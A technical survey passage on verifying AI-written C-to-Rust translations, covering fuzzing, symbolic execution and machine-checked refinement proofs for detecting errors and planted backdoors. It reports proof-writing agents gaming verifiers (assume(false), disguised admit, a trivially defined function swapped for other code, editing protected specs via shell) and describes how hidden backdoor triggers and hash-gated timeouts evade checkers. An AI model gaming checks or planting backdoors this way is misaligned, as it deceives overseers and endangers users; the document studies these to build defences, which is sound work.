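Differential fuzzing assumes that the original C program's output is correct. This assumption fails when an input triggers undefined behaviour in that program.

The usual remedy is to compile the C program a second time with sanitizers, which add checks to the program and report errors such as out-of-bounds accesses while it runs. Whenever the fuzzer finds a difference, the tester first runs the input through this version. The tester can then sort the result:

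| C source | Rust target | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Defined result | Different result, error or crash | The translation is wrong |
| Undefined behaviour | Controlled error | The C has a bug, and the Rust contains it |
| Undefined behaviour | Ordinary-looking result | The C has a bug, and a person must decide what the result should be |
| Undefined behaviour | Undefined behaviour in unsafe code | The port has kept the bug |

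No comparison is possible on the inputs in the last three rows, but they are a convenient place for a planted change, like the backdoor in the password program's longer arguments. The tester should either run the target on these inputs and require a controlled error, or repair the C and repeat the comparison.

Sanitizers also miss some bugs. AddressSanitizer, the most common one for memory errors, does not detect reads of uninitialised memory or writes that run from one field of a structure into the next. A difference may therefore come from undefined behaviour even when no sanitizer reports an error, so somebody has to look at the code.

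### A Linux video driver, fuzzed and then partly proved

Whether a C operation is undefined can also depend on how the code's owner compiles it. The company Runtime Verification encountered this when it rewrote part of a Linux driver for USB cameras. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes the work, in which the team used language models at every step.

A camera describes the video formats it supports in a block of data called a descriptor. The driver's parser goes through it twice, first to count the entries and reserve memory for them, then to write them into that memory. In 2024 it emerged that the second pass could write more entries than the first had counted, past the end of the reserved memory. Attackers used this bug as one step in unlocking phones. The same function also had a buffer overflow in 2008.

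The team copied the parser out of the kernel byte for byte and replaced only the code around it with stubs. They also kept the counting pass. A large fixed block of memory would have been simpler, but the 2024 error could not have occurred with one, so the tests would have shown nothing about that error. The Rust version has the same C interface and fills in the same result structure, so the harness could compare the results field by field.

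The fuzzer found a difference in the size of a frame buffer. The driver calculates this size by multiplying the bits per pixel by the width and the height, then dividing by 8. The product is a signed 32-bit number and can overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined. Linux's developers compile the kernel with an option that makes signed numbers wrap around when they overflow. The team had left this option out of its harness, so the compiler had optimised the C differently. The difference disappeared when the team used the kernel's own options. The final run executed the code 54,019 times without finding another difference, and it reached 93% of the code's edges, the possible steps from one block of instructions to the next.

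Both versions now calculated the same wrong frame size. If a descriptor specifies 16 bits per pixel and a picture of 16,384 by 16,384 pixels, the product is exactly 2³², which wraps round to 0, so the driver records a size of 0 bytes instead of 512 megabytes. Klaus' team noticed this only when it stopped comparing the results and looked at the value itself. The error does not let anyone corrupt memory, because the driver limits its copying to the memory it actually reserved. But a size of 0 makes the video queue setup fail, which may crash a kernel that treats warnings as fatal. Another developer had reported the problem ten days earlier. The team reviewed that developer's patch, found a remaining way to get a size of 0, and submitted a series of three patches.

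Translations may often inherit errors this way. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) found that some classes of C vulnerability persist in the Rust that language models produce.

The team also checked that its harness would detect the kind of error it was looking for by putting the 2024 bug back into both versions and running them on the same input. The C version wrote out of bounds, which AddressSanitizer reported, and the Rust version stopped safely.

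To rule out memory errors on every input, the team converted the Rust parser to Lean with the tools Charon and Aeneas and proved that no input leads to undefined behaviour. Much of this already follows from the use of safe Rust. A harder theorem states that the counting pass never counts fewer entries than the second pass writes, which rules out the 2024 error. The team has not yet finished proving that the parser never stops with an error on a well-formed descriptor, because four intermediate results are missing.

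AI systems wrote parts of the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them. One of these systems, Aleph, found a counterexample to a statement about the counting pass that had looked obviously true. A running total in the statement had no upper limit and could overflow. The team added the limit that valid input already guarantees.

These theorems cover only the Rust parser and don't compare it with the C one, so a parser that ignored half of a camera's formats in both passes could satisfy them. The evidence that the Rust version behaves like the C version is still the 54,019 executions, which Google's fuzzer would have completed in under two and a half minutes.

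### What a clean run shows

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all inputs exposes a fault, and that a tester draws *n* inputs independently at random. Each one misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

After a clean run, the tester can ask how large *p* could be without making that outcome surprising. The convention is to rule out values of *p* for which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

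*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the fault could still affect up to about 0.3% of inputs.

*CINDER*, a thesis from Vanderbilt University, builds this kind of calculation into a tool for checking C-to-Rust translations. If *k* of *n* tests pass, the tool reports the pass rate *k*/*n* together with a Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives the range of true pass rates compatible with the result. The calculation is exact and does not rely on the usual bell-curve approximation, which fails when every test passes. At the 95% level, ten passes out of ten give an interval from 69% to 100%, while 1,000 out of 1,000 give one from 99.63% to 100%. Both would otherwise appear as a pass rate of 100%. (The second interval allows a failure rate of 0.37% instead of 0.3% because it splits the 5% between its upper and lower ends.)

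The next table applies the 3/*n* rule to the numbers in this section, assuming clean runs and independent inputs. The last column gives the chance of hitting a trigger that is one particular value, if every test tries a random 64-bit value.

| Tests | Number | Upper bound on *p* | Chance of hitting the 64-bit trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux parser, fuzzing | 54,019 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 340 trillion |
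| giflib, real files | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 610 billion |
| giflib, fuzzing | 200 million | 1 in 67 million | 1 in 92 billion |
| A million a second for a year | 32 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion | About 2 in a million |

The bounds for the two fuzzing runs are only rough guides. A coverage-guided fuzzer makes new inputs from old ones, so its tests are not independent, and its inputs are more unusual than typical files. Google's 30 million real files come closer to being independent, typical inputs. If they are a fair sample of the GIFs that Google handles, a clean result means that probably fewer than one in 10 million of those GIFs would decode differently. That is good enough for most uses of a picture decoder, though a company that decoded a billion GIFs a day could still decode up to 100 of them wrongly each day.

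The fraction *p* depends on how the tester chooses the inputs as well as on the fault. Suppose a decoder mishandles images with a width of zero. Real GIFs almost never have that width, so 30 million of them could easily miss the fault. A GIF stores its width in 16 bits, so a fuzzer that fills them at random will produce a zero about once in 65,536 tries. It has a 95% chance of finding the fault within about 200,000 tests, which take less than ten minutes at Google's rate. Using both kinds of input, as Google did, therefore protects better against accidental faults than using more of either kind alone.

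Even extensive fuzzing misses ordinary bugs. Google has fuzzed V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, for years. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the vulnerabilities that two of the company's tools reported in V8 over six months. The fuzzer found 37 and an AI system that reads the code found 45, with an overlap of 25%. This comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, which was about 60% in separate experiments, but either figure leaves many bugs that only one of the methods could find. Neither tool was comparing a translation with its original, but it would still be optimistic to expect six days of fuzzing to find every bug in even a small decoder.

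### When an attacker chooses the input

An attacker who plants a change knows how to trigger it. If the trigger occurs once in 2⁶⁴ random inputs, *p* is practically zero for the tester but 1 for the attacker, who sends exactly that input. The bound of 3/*n* is still correct, but it applies only to the tester's inputs and doesn't limit what happens with the attacker's.

Running more tests does not help much. A thousand machines, each running a million tests a second for a year, would have only about a 0.2% chance of hitting the trigger. The attacker can easily cancel the gain by lengthening the trigger, because each extra bit doubles the number of tests required.

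Coverage guidance can improve these odds enormously, depending on how the program checks its input. If the program checks eight bytes one at a time and runs new code after each correct byte, the fuzzer can detect each correct byte and build on it. It needs an average of 256 tries per byte, or about 2,000 in all, once it is changing the right bytes. If a nearly correct input runs exactly the same code as a completely wrong one, coverage doesn't help and the fuzzer has to guess. Some fuzzers also record the values that a program compares with its input and try those, which finds many conditions that coverage alone would miss. These methods work well on accidental faults because nobody arranged the surrounding code to keep a fuzzer out. An owner who suspects the translator cannot assume this, and in experiments with planted bugs, fuzzing has missed some that proofs caught.

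After a long run, the owner can also use the coverage record to list the parts of the target that no input reached and compare them with the source. Unreached code that handles a rare error in both versions is probably harmless, but any that has no counterpart in the source needs an explanation. In a library of 3,000 lines, a person can read all the unreached code. This check can miss a planted change in code that ordinary inputs also run, but it directs the reader to code the fuzzer never tested.

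Symbolic execution does not have to guess such a trigger, because it starts from the code that tests for it.

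## VERT, cozy and Heimdall: comparing programs on symbolic inputs

Symbolic execution collects the conditions for each path, including any comparison between the input and a trigger. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, can then find an input that takes that path.

### One pair of functions

Suppose a C program keeps a list of blocked users, and this function checks whether a user is on it:

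```c
int blocked(uint64_t user, const uint64_t *list, size_t n) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (list[i] == user) return 1;
    return 0;
}
```

A model translates it into Rust:

```rust
fn blocked(user: u64, list: &[u64]) -> bool {
    if user == K { return false; }
    for id in list.iter().take(16) {
        if *id == user { return true; }
    }
    false
}
```

`K` stands for one particular 64-bit number. The translation never blocks user `K`, and it checks only the first 16 entries, so a blocked user further down the list gets in.

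Lists with at most one entry are enough to expose the first fault. On such lists the two functions have seven paths between them:

| Path | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | n = 0 | 0 |
| Source 2 | n = 1 and list[0] = user | 1 |
| Source 3 | n = 1 and list[0] ≠ user | 0 |
| Target 1 | user = K | 0 |
| Target 2 | user ≠ K and n = 0 | 0 |
| Target 3 | user ≠ K, n = 1 and list[0] = user | 1 |
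| Target 4 | user ≠ K, n = 1 and list[0] ≠ user | 0 |

For each of the 12 pairs of a source path and a target path, the checker asks the solver whether some input follows both paths and produces different results. For source 2 and target 1, the query is

n = 1 ∧ list[0] = user ∧ user = K ∧ 1 ≠ 0

This has a solution, with user `K` and a list that contains only `K`. It is a counterexample that anyone can confirm by running both functions on it. To find it, a random test would have to pick `K` as both the user and the list entry, which has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance. The other 11 queries have no solution, because either their conditions contradict each other or the results are the same.

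Bounded model checking compares the two programs on all executions up to a fixed number of loop iterations. It typically copies the loop body that many times and gives the solver one large formula instead of a separate query for each path. Suppose the model has removed the first fault and the checker uses a bound of eight iterations. The checker correctly reports no difference for runs within that bound. But it misses the second fault, which appears only when the source program finds the user in the 17th entry or later, because reaching that entry takes at least 17 iterations.

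A checker can test whether its bound was high enough by using an *unwinding check*, which determines whether any allowed input needs another turn of the loop. The check fails for `blocked` at any practical bound because the list can be very long. If the program limited its lists to 32 entries, a bound of 32 would cover every run, and the result would be complete.

### A reference that no model wrote

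To compare programs in two languages, a checker needs both in a form it can execute. *VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) converts the source to Rust mechanically. An ordinary compiler turns the C into WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format that web browsers can run, and a tool called rWasm turns the WebAssembly into Rust. The result is more than ten times as long as the model's translation and close to unreadable, but VERT uses it only as a reference and discards it afterwards. No language model takes part in the conversion, so the reference does not share the model's mistakes.

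VERT must find where the input enters this unreadable code and where the output leaves it. It starts from a sample call, such as one that reverses the digits of 123 and should return 321. It changes the input to 456 and the expected output to 654, converts the program again and looks for the constants that changed. It then replaces those constants with variables. A harness runs the reference and the model's translation on the same input and checks that their outputs match.

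The same harness supports three checks, each limited to 120 seconds. The first is property-based testing, which tries random inputs. The second uses Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, without the unwinding check. In the third, VERT raises the bound until the unwinding check also passes. If Kani runs out of time, the translation fails. The model receives any counterexamples and tries again, up to 20 times.

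Yang and colleagues tested VERT mainly on solutions to programming contests. With Anthropic's Claude 2 as the translator, they obtained these results for C and C++:

| Number of translations that | C (520 programs) | C++ (569 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 339 | 539 |
| Passed random tests | 209 | 295 |
| Passed the bounded check | 193 | 233 |
| Passed with the unwinding check | 15 | 19 |

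Claude 2 dates from 2023, and a current model would do much better in the first two rows. The drop in the last row is due more to the checker than to the model. Of the programs that Kani failed to verify, 86% loop explicitly over their input, as `blocked` does. The counterexamples helped Claude considerably. Without them, only 29 of the C translations passed the bounded check. Eniser and colleagues had seen no such benefit from giving models the inputs that their fuzzer found.

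Even a pass in the last row covers only some inputs, so an owner needs to read the restrictions together with the result. VERT generates arrays only up to the size in the sample call. If the sample call for `blocked` used a list of three entries, the translation could pass the strongest check even if it ignored every entry after the 16th. VERT also lets the user restrict text to ASCII, the basic English character set, because Rust's Unicode strings can otherwise crash the reference. This avoids false alarms but excludes the kind of text on which Hassnain found that translated programs crashed.

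### Differences without a counterexample

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses symbolic execution to produce formulas for the C and the Rust, then compares them without a solver. It compiles both programs to LLVM's intermediate code and runs each function in KLEE, a symbolic execution engine, which produces a formula for every value the function returns or writes for its caller. RustAssure represents each formula as a graph and counts the changes needed to turn the C graph into the Rust one. If the count is zero, it treats the values as equivalent.

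A count above zero does not prove that the functions differ. The formulas `x + x` and `2 * x` have different graphs but always give the same value. RustAssure removes some known harmless differences, such as Rust's conversions of numbers to wider types, but it cannot recognise them all. In the two libraries that Bai and Palit checked by hand, 85.7% and 88.2% of the reports were real errors. A solver could settle the remaining cases by finding an input on which the functions differ or showing that none exists. Bai and Palit did not include one because they wanted to keep the implementation simple.

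Their method still found serious errors. One function in the u8c library decodes the next character of a text. If the character's second byte is invalid, both versions return −1, but the C version stores the first byte and the Rust version stores a half-decoded value. For the hexadecimal bytes C2 and 41, the C version stores C2 and the Rust version stores 02. The library's tests check only the −1. Another translation mishandled the end of a CSV file because one case of the C `switch` continues into the next, which the cases of a Rust `match` do not do.

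Bai and Palit list 20 faulty functions of this kind. The fuzzer in FLOURINE, Eniser and colleagues' system, detected only one of them, but it could not run the other 19 to completion, in 14 cases because it did not support the type of an argument. The result is therefore weaker evidence against fuzzing than it looks, and a better harness might well have found some of the errors.

Across five libraries, GPT-4o produced Rust that compiled for 158 of 176 functions, and 72% of the values those functions returned matched the C. RustAssure can check a function even if the functions it calls don't compile, because it replaces their results with unknown values. This makes it useful early in a migration, when much of the code is still broken, but a match then depends on the called functions being correct too.

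### Deciding which differences are intended

A good translation of a faulty C program should behave differently from the original, so the owner may learn more from a list of differences than from a verdict on whether the two programs are equivalent. In *Finding a Crab in the C*, Helbling, Leach-Krouse and Crystal (2026) describe cozy, a tool that produces such a list. They originally built cozy at the engineering company Draper to check small patches to compiled programs.

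cozy runs the compiled C and Rust programs separately on the same symbolic input. It pairs their final states in the same way as the paths of `blocked`, and for each pair it asks the solver Z3 whether the results can differ. Most pairs are impossible, and cozy saves time by remembering why. Once it has learned that n = 0 contradicts n = 1, it skips every other pair that contains both conditions. VERT's harness runs one function after the other, so the checker may have to explore the second function again for every path through the first.

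The compiled programs may store the same data in different places, so the developer first has to write down which locations correspond. cozy then shows the developer each difference, with example inputs and a comparison of the two runs. The developer marks each one as intended or as an error. If the tool has explored every path, the programs are equivalent apart from the differences the developer approved.

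This is hard for the reviewer, who must know what the C program was supposed to do and judge a whole class of inputs from a few examples. For the second fault in `blocked`, cozy would report that the C blocks some users on long lists whom the Rust lets in. If a comment in the Rust code explained that the limit of 16 prevents reads past the end of the list, a common error in C, a hurried reviewer could approve the change as a security fix. Claude wrote long justifications of this sort for its workarounds in Bun.

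Some harmful changes would not appear in the list. The C version of the password program lets in users who enter certain long wrong passwords. A correct Rust version refuses them, and the reviewer rightly approves this difference. But if a model has added a backdoor to the Rust version that accepts one of these passwords, cozy finds no difference to report for that password, because the C version accepts it too.

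The reviewer can prevent this by writing down what the target should do instead of only approving what changed. For the password program, the target should refuse every argument longer than eight bytes. cozy can check such conditions during symbolic execution. Repairing the C before the comparison would also expose the backdoor. Helbling and colleagues have not measured how often reviewers approve a harmful change.

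Their experiments were small and used handwritten translations and the output of C2Rust, not code from a language model. For short arrays, cozy verified that insertion sort in C gives the same results as a Rust version and as bubble sort, a different algorithm. It also verified an image-blurring program for small images. The third program advanced a date and time by one second. Its C and Rust versions differed when numbers overflowed, so the researchers restricted the year and other fields to sensible values. This is reasonable for a clock, but the check would miss a backdoor that takes effect in the year 1,000,000.

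In the same program, the Rust compiler had replaced a remainder calculation with faster multiplications and bit operations, and Z3 could not show that the result was the same. Helbling and colleagues got an answer by turning off all compiler optimisations. Developers would normally ship the optimised version of a real program, so applying the result to that version would also depend on the optimiser being correct.

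### Small programs inside the Linux kernel

Linux lets administrators load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel to filter network traffic, enforce security rules or record system activity. Because these programs have access to the kernel, a verifier checks them before they run. It rejects a program unless it can establish that the program will finish, stay within its memory and call only permitted kernel functions, known as helpers.

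These restrictions also make symbolic comparison feasible. The programs are short, their loops are bounded, and they store persistent data mostly in maps, which are tables they share with other programs. An observer can therefore describe a run by its return value, the final contents of the maps and the events it sent. C and Rust versions both compile to eBPF instructions, so one symbolic execution engine can run both.

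In *HEIMDALL*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) use this to check translations written by language models. Their tool, Heimdall, compiles the Rust, loads it into the kernel's verifier and rejects code that bypasses the safe interfaces of Aya, a Rust library for eBPF. It then executes the C and Rust versions symbolically and uses Z3 to check whether their observable results can differ.

One of their examples counts how often each process reads a file. The program gets the number *p* of the current process and looks it up in a map. If *p* has an entry with value *v*, the program changes it to *v* + 1. Otherwise it adds an entry with the value 1. It returns 0 either way. To compare whole maps, Heimdall asks about an arbitrary key *q*. After a run, the value stored under *q* is

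- the old value, if *q* ≠ *p*;
- *v* + 1, if *q* = *p* and the map already had an entry for *p*;
- 1, if *q* = *p* and it did not.

A similar formula describes whether *q* has an entry. Heimdall builds corresponding formulas for the Rust version, and Z3 looks for a process number, an initial map and a key for which the two versions disagree. If the Rust version mistakenly started new entries at 0, Z3 would find the error by choosing *q* = *p* and a map without an entry for *p*. When a program writes to a map several times, the formula checks the latest write first, so it gives the right answer even if two unknown keys are equal.

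When a helper returns something that neither program controls, such as the time, Heimdall represents it with the same unknown value in both programs. It also assumes that every helper call succeeds and that uninitialised memory contains zeros. Without these assumptions, Heimdall would report a difference whenever the Rust handled an error that the C ignored.

Because of the first assumption, a verified translation can do anything when a helper fails. Suppose a security program reads a file name from a process's memory to decide whether the process may open the file. The Rust version could allow access whenever the read fails, and the equivalence check would not detect it. An attacker may be able to cause this failure by supplying an invalid address. Heimdall requires the Rust to handle the error explicitly, but it does not check that the handling is right. Dasu and colleagues can switch off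 both assumptions when they look for bugs. An owner could do the same to inspect the error branches separately.

Two processors may also update the same entry in a shared map at once. If both read the value 5 and write back 6, one count is lost. Programs avoid this with atomic instructions, which complete the update in one step. Heimdall examines each run in isolation, where atomic and ordinary updates have the same effect. It therefore counts the atomic instructions in both versions and reports an error if the Rust has fewer. This catches a translation that drops atomic instructions, but not one that uses the right number in the wrong places.

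Dasu and colleagues collected 119 eBPF programs, including network filters and widely used monitoring tools, and left out four that Aya does not support. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 produced translations that passed every check for 109 of the remaining 115, averaging $3.04 and 18 minutes each. Three more passed in part, and the last three exceeded the limits of the analysis. In a comparison on 51 programs, the Rust from four agents without access to Heimdall always compiled, and the kernel accepted 71% to 96% of it, but only 12% to 22% was equivalent to the C. Some of the differences were minor, such as keeping a value in a map instead of a global variable, but compiling and passing the kernel's verifier were still weak evidence of equivalence.

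When Z3 finds a difference, a language model classifies it as an error in the translation or in the original C. The model cannot mark anything as verified, which limits the risk. If it attributes the error to the translation, the agent has to repair the translation and pass all the checks again; if it attributes the error to the C, Heimdall stops and a developer reviews the case. The model can still do harm by attributing a bug in the C to the translation, because the repair then copies the bug into the Rust.

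The project found nine bugs in the C programs, and their developers have fixed eight. One program, which reports the commands that people type into a shell, filled in only part of each 84-byte record it sent out, so the rest contained leftover kernel memory. Such leaks in two of the programs revealed the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomises to make attacks harder.

Dasu and colleagues also tested the checker with 119 small edits that changed the behaviour of eBPF programs, and it caught all of them. In another test, they put bugs into 16 C programs before translating them, and Heimdall reported 13. In one of the other three, the C program sent private kernel data along with a public record, and the agent reproduced the leak in its translation. Heimdall marked the translation as verified because the two programs were equivalent.

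### Why ordinary programs are harder

The first difficulty is the number of paths. `blocked` stops at the first match, so each additional list entry adds only two paths. If it counted all the matches, each entry would double the number of paths, and a list of 30 entries would produce about a billion. This growth is called *path explosion*. Heimdall stops after 50,000 paths, and a program with 16 independent yes-or-no decisions has 65,536. Bounded model checking avoids listing the paths one by one, but the solver still has to handle the combinations.

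Loops multiply these decisions, and in ordinary programs the number of iterations often depends on the input. One remedy is to prove a loop invariant, a statement that holds after every iteration. For `blocked`, the invariant would be that none of the entries examined so far matches the user. A proof that uses this invariant covers lists of any length. Yang and colleagues tried this by hand on five translations that had exceeded Kani's time limit, and succeeded with three. A 15-line function that reads a number from text required 92 lines of specification and proof.

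Pointers also add cases. Suppose a function writes 1 through one pointer and 2 through another, then reads through the first. It gets 2 if both pointers hold the same address and 1 otherwise, and the checker must consider both possibilities. Linked structures such as trees can contain any number of pointers, and RustAssure follows them to a depth of ten. Yang and colleagues also tried VERT on 14 pieces of real C code that use pointers heavily. Seven translations passed the random tests and two passed the bounded check. The longest of the seven came from 32 lines of C.

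Finally, the solver may take too long. Bai and Palit's analysis of GPT-4o's translations took 5 to 15 hours per library on eight processor cores, and the largest library had 3,039 lines. An attacker can also cause a timeout deliberately. The target could compute a cryptographic hash of its input, which nobody knows how to reverse, and open the backdoor only if the hash has a certain value. The solver would then run out of time without finding the trigger. An owner who treats a timeout as a failed check, as VERT does, will reject the translation, but one who takes it to mean that no difference exists will accept the backdoor.

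Checking functions separately makes larger programs manageable. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write a contract for each function, stating what the function requires from its callers and what it guarantees. A bounded model checker then verifies each function against its contract, using the contracts of the functions it calls in place of their code. On 29 Linux driver programs with known errors, this method found 18 of the errors, while the same checker found 10 when run on whole programs.

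The contracts can also hide errors. If a model writes that a function never receives a list of more than 16 entries, the checker will not examine longer lists. Sun and colleagues therefore use the solver to check any later tightening of a contract against the program's own calls to the function. Calls from outside the program remain unchecked, and a clean result holds only up to the loop bound.

Their system checks a single program for errors and does not compare a translation with its source. An owner could extend the idea by comparing each C function with its Rust counterpart, but only where the model kept the same division into functions. The comparison would still cover only a bounded number of loop iterations, unlike the refinement proofs by Kim and colleagues.

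## R2C2: machine-checked proofs that a translation refines its source

R2C2, a tool by Kim and colleagues, compares a C program with its Rust translation without limiting the number of loop iterations. AI agents write a proof that the Rust refines the C, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it. The researchers tried R2C2 on a language model's translations of 519 short C programs and obtained proofs for 486.

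Each proof covers every input the user allows. But it constrains the translation only where the C code has defined behaviour, and many C vulnerabilities involve undefined behaviour.

### Comparing two languages in a third

Refinement compares two sets of traces, so both programs need mathematical descriptions that produce the same kind of trace. Researchers developed the existing descriptions of C and Rust independently, and the two treat values and memory differently. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by compiling both programs to LLVM IR, LLVM's intermediate code, which RustAssure also uses. They describe LLVM IR with a variant of Vellvm, an existing description written in Rocq.

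The same data can still be laid out differently in the memory of the two compiled programs. The running example, `has_duplicate`, reports whether a list of integers contains any number twice. The C version copies the list into a local array, sorts the copy and compares neighbouring numbers. The Rust version does the same with a `Vec`, Rust's growable list. The C array is a plain block of numbers, while the `Vec` has a 24-byte header that contains a capacity, a length and the address of a separate block that holds the numbers.

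R2C2 relates the two through an *abstract value*, here simply a list of integers *vs*. For integers of four bytes, the definitions amount to this:

- An array at address *p* with length *n* represents *vs* if *vs* has *n* elements and the memory at *p* + 4*i* contains *vs*[*i*] for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1.
- A `Vec` with its header at address *h* represents *vs* if the header contains a capacity, an address *d* and the length *n*, and the array at *d* with length *n* represents *vs*.

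There are similar definitions for text, structs, two-dimensional tables and files. R2C2 then generates a small program for each language, called a driver, which runs the compiled function:

1. The driver receives an abstract value as input, such as the list [5, 3, 5], and the trace records it.
2. If the input breaks a restriction that the user has set, the driver returns immediately.
3. Otherwise it stores the list in memory in the form its language expects and runs the function.
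4. It converts the return value, and any memory that the arguments point to, back to abstract values, which complete the trace.

The traces therefore contain lists and numbers instead of memory addresses, and a C trace and a Rust trace can be equal.

R2C2 uses models of 25 C and 49 Rust library functions, such as `sort`, instead of examining their code. In the model of sorting, if an array represents *vs* before the call, it represents a sorted rearrangement of *vs* afterwards. Kim and colleagues proved such statements for their C models, but the owner has to trust the ones for Rust. R2C2 treats a call to a function without a model as undefined behaviour. This is useful against planted changes, because a translation that secretly opened a network connection on an input the C handles properly could not get a proof.

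### Following both loops at once

For the input [5, 3, 5], both versions of `has_duplicate` sort their copy to [3, 5, 5]. The C loop then counts upwards with an index *i*. The compiled Rust loop instead tracks the address of the current element and the number of elements left.

| Turn | C index *i* | Rust position | Elements left in Rust | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 and 5 differ |
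| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 and 5 match, so both return true |

To cover every list, the proof needs an invariant that relates the two loops. At the start of each turn:

- both copies represent the same sorted list *ws* of length *n*;
- *i* is at least 1 and less than *n*;
- the Rust loop is at position *i* − 1 and has *n* − *i* + 1 elements left.

The agent first shows that this holds when the loops begin, with *i* = 1. (For lists with fewer than two elements, both functions return false without comparing anything.) It then follows one iteration of each loop from an arbitrary *i*. Both loops compare *ws*[*i* − 1] with *ws*[*i*]. If the numbers are equal, both functions return true. If they differ and *i* + 1 = *n*, both return false. Otherwise both loops start another iteration with *i* + 1, and the invariant holds again. The argument works for any *i*, so it covers lists of any length. It uses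 coinduction, which also works for loops that never end.

The faulty translation of `blocked` could not pass such a proof, because its loop ends after 16 entries while the C loop continues, and because it can give the wrong answer for user `K` on a list with one entry.

Only the part of the proof that tracks the two functions is specific to each translation. Kim and colleagues proved the rest in advance for all programs, including the step that replaces library calls with the code that models them.

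### Guards on the agents

R2C2 uses two agents. The first pairs the arguments of the C function with those of the Rust function and chooses the kind of abstract value for each pair. Ordinary code then generates the drivers and the theorem. The second agent writes the missing part of the proof under four rules:

- It may edit only its own proof files.
- It may not weaken the theorem.
- The Rocq kernel must accept the finished proof.
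- The proof may not add axioms, which Rocq accepts without proof, or use `admit`, which skips a step.

If the agent concludes that the theorem is false, it has to supply an input on which the programs differ. R2C2 then runs both programs on that input. It runs the C program using an executable form of its LLVM IR description, so that it can detect undefined behaviour.

Models try the shortcuts that the last rule forbids. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, cites two systems that write proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust code. In one, the model learned to insert `assume(false)`, which makes any statement provable. In the other, a filter rejected 12% of the proposed proofs as unsafe. *TLA-Verus* (2026) lists disguised versions of these shortcuts, such as a macro that expands to the forbidden command or an import that renames `admit` to `shh`. In a transcript from *Verifier-Grounded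 Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an agent whose `assume false` has just failed an audit reasons that a plain `assume` might be allowed because the rules do not explicitly forbid it.

A search for forbidden words can miss such tricks, but Rocq can list every axiom that a finished theorem depends on, however the author introduced it. R2C2's proofs depend on eight axioms, all from the libraries it is built on.

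Protecting the theorem itself is harder, because an agent might find a way to edit the file that contains it. Philipp tested this by attacking a system in which agents write verified checkers and may not change the approved specifications. The checkers withstood every attack, but the code and procedures that enforced the rules failed in six places. For example, the system blocked changes to a specification through the editing tools but not through shell commands. Another attack made a checker print "verified" for a proof it had rejected. Philipp fixed all six gaps, but the guards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could probably disable them if it tried.

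*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that write verified software in Lean, uses a simpler defence. Its grader puts only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh copy of the project and checks the result there. An owner could do the same with R2C2 by regenerating the theorem from the two programs, adding the agent's proof and running Rocq on a machine the agent cannot reach.

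Ye and colleagues also saw an agent cheat without changing the theorem. The agent had to write a function that finds the length of a shortest path and prove it correct. It defined the function as whatever answer satisfies the specification, which made the proof trivial, and instructed Lean to run different code in its place. That code gave the same results as the reference program on 20,440 generated graphs, but the proof did not apply to it. R2C2 is less vulnerable to this trick because the compiler, not the agent, produces the LLVM IR that appears in the theorem.

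The first agent's choices also need checking, because they become part of the theorem. Suppose a C function `pay(from, to)` becomes a Rust function that treats its first argument as the recipient. If the agent pairs `from` with the second Rust argument, the drivers pass the accounts in swapped order and the proof succeeds. A caller that keeps the original order will send the money in the wrong direction. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019) warn in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* that a badly chosen relation between source and target can make a correctness theorem true of every compiler. The owner should therefore review the pairing, which is short.

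### Results on 519 translations

The C programs come from the collection Yang and colleagues used to test VERT. They average 13.3 lines, and the longest has 154. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol translated them into Rust, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the proofs. R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct, reported counterexamples for 26 and failed on seven. Four of the seven use recursive structs, such as the nodes of a linked list, which R2C2 does not support.

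The 94% success rate would probably be lower on other programs, because Kim and colleagues used this collection to decide which data types and library functions to model.

Only three of the 26 counterexamples revealed real translation errors. One error appears only with an enormous text. The function turns the digits of a text into numbers, and the C version stores the length of the text in a 32-bit `int`. For a text of 2³² + 3 digits, the following happens:

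1. The C function `strlen` returns the correct length, 4,294,967,299.
2. The `int` keeps only the lowest 32 bits of this number, so the program continues with a length of 3.
3. The C version reserves an array of four numbers, with positions 0 to 3, and converts the first three digits.
4. The Rust version also calculates a length of 3 and reserves four numbers, but its loop goes through the whole text. The fourth digit belongs at position 4, which does not exist, so the program stops with an error.

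The C standard lets the compiler define the result of storing too large a length in an `int`, so this is not undefined behaviour, and the Rust version should have reproduced the result. Neither version handles the text sensibly, but an attacker who can submit four gigabytes of digits could stop the Rust program. A fuzzer would be very unlikely to try a text that large.

The other two errors involve running out of memory. The C function `calloc` reports the failure and lets the program continue, while Rust's `vec!` stops the program. Many developers would accept this difference, and Kim and colleagues suggest that one could change the models so that allocation never fails.

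The 23 false counterexamples use inputs that trigger undefined behaviour in the C source, which is signed overflow in 20 cases. Clang had compiled the undefined operation to code with a definite result, and R2C2 checked the Rust against that result. The TRACTOR evaluators, who define C's behaviour by what LLVM does, might have counted some of these as real differences. The counterexamples are still worth the code owner's attention, because an attacker may be able to supply the same inputs.

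Kim and colleagues ran VERT and RustAssure on the same translations:

| Tool | Proved or validated | Counterexample or difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

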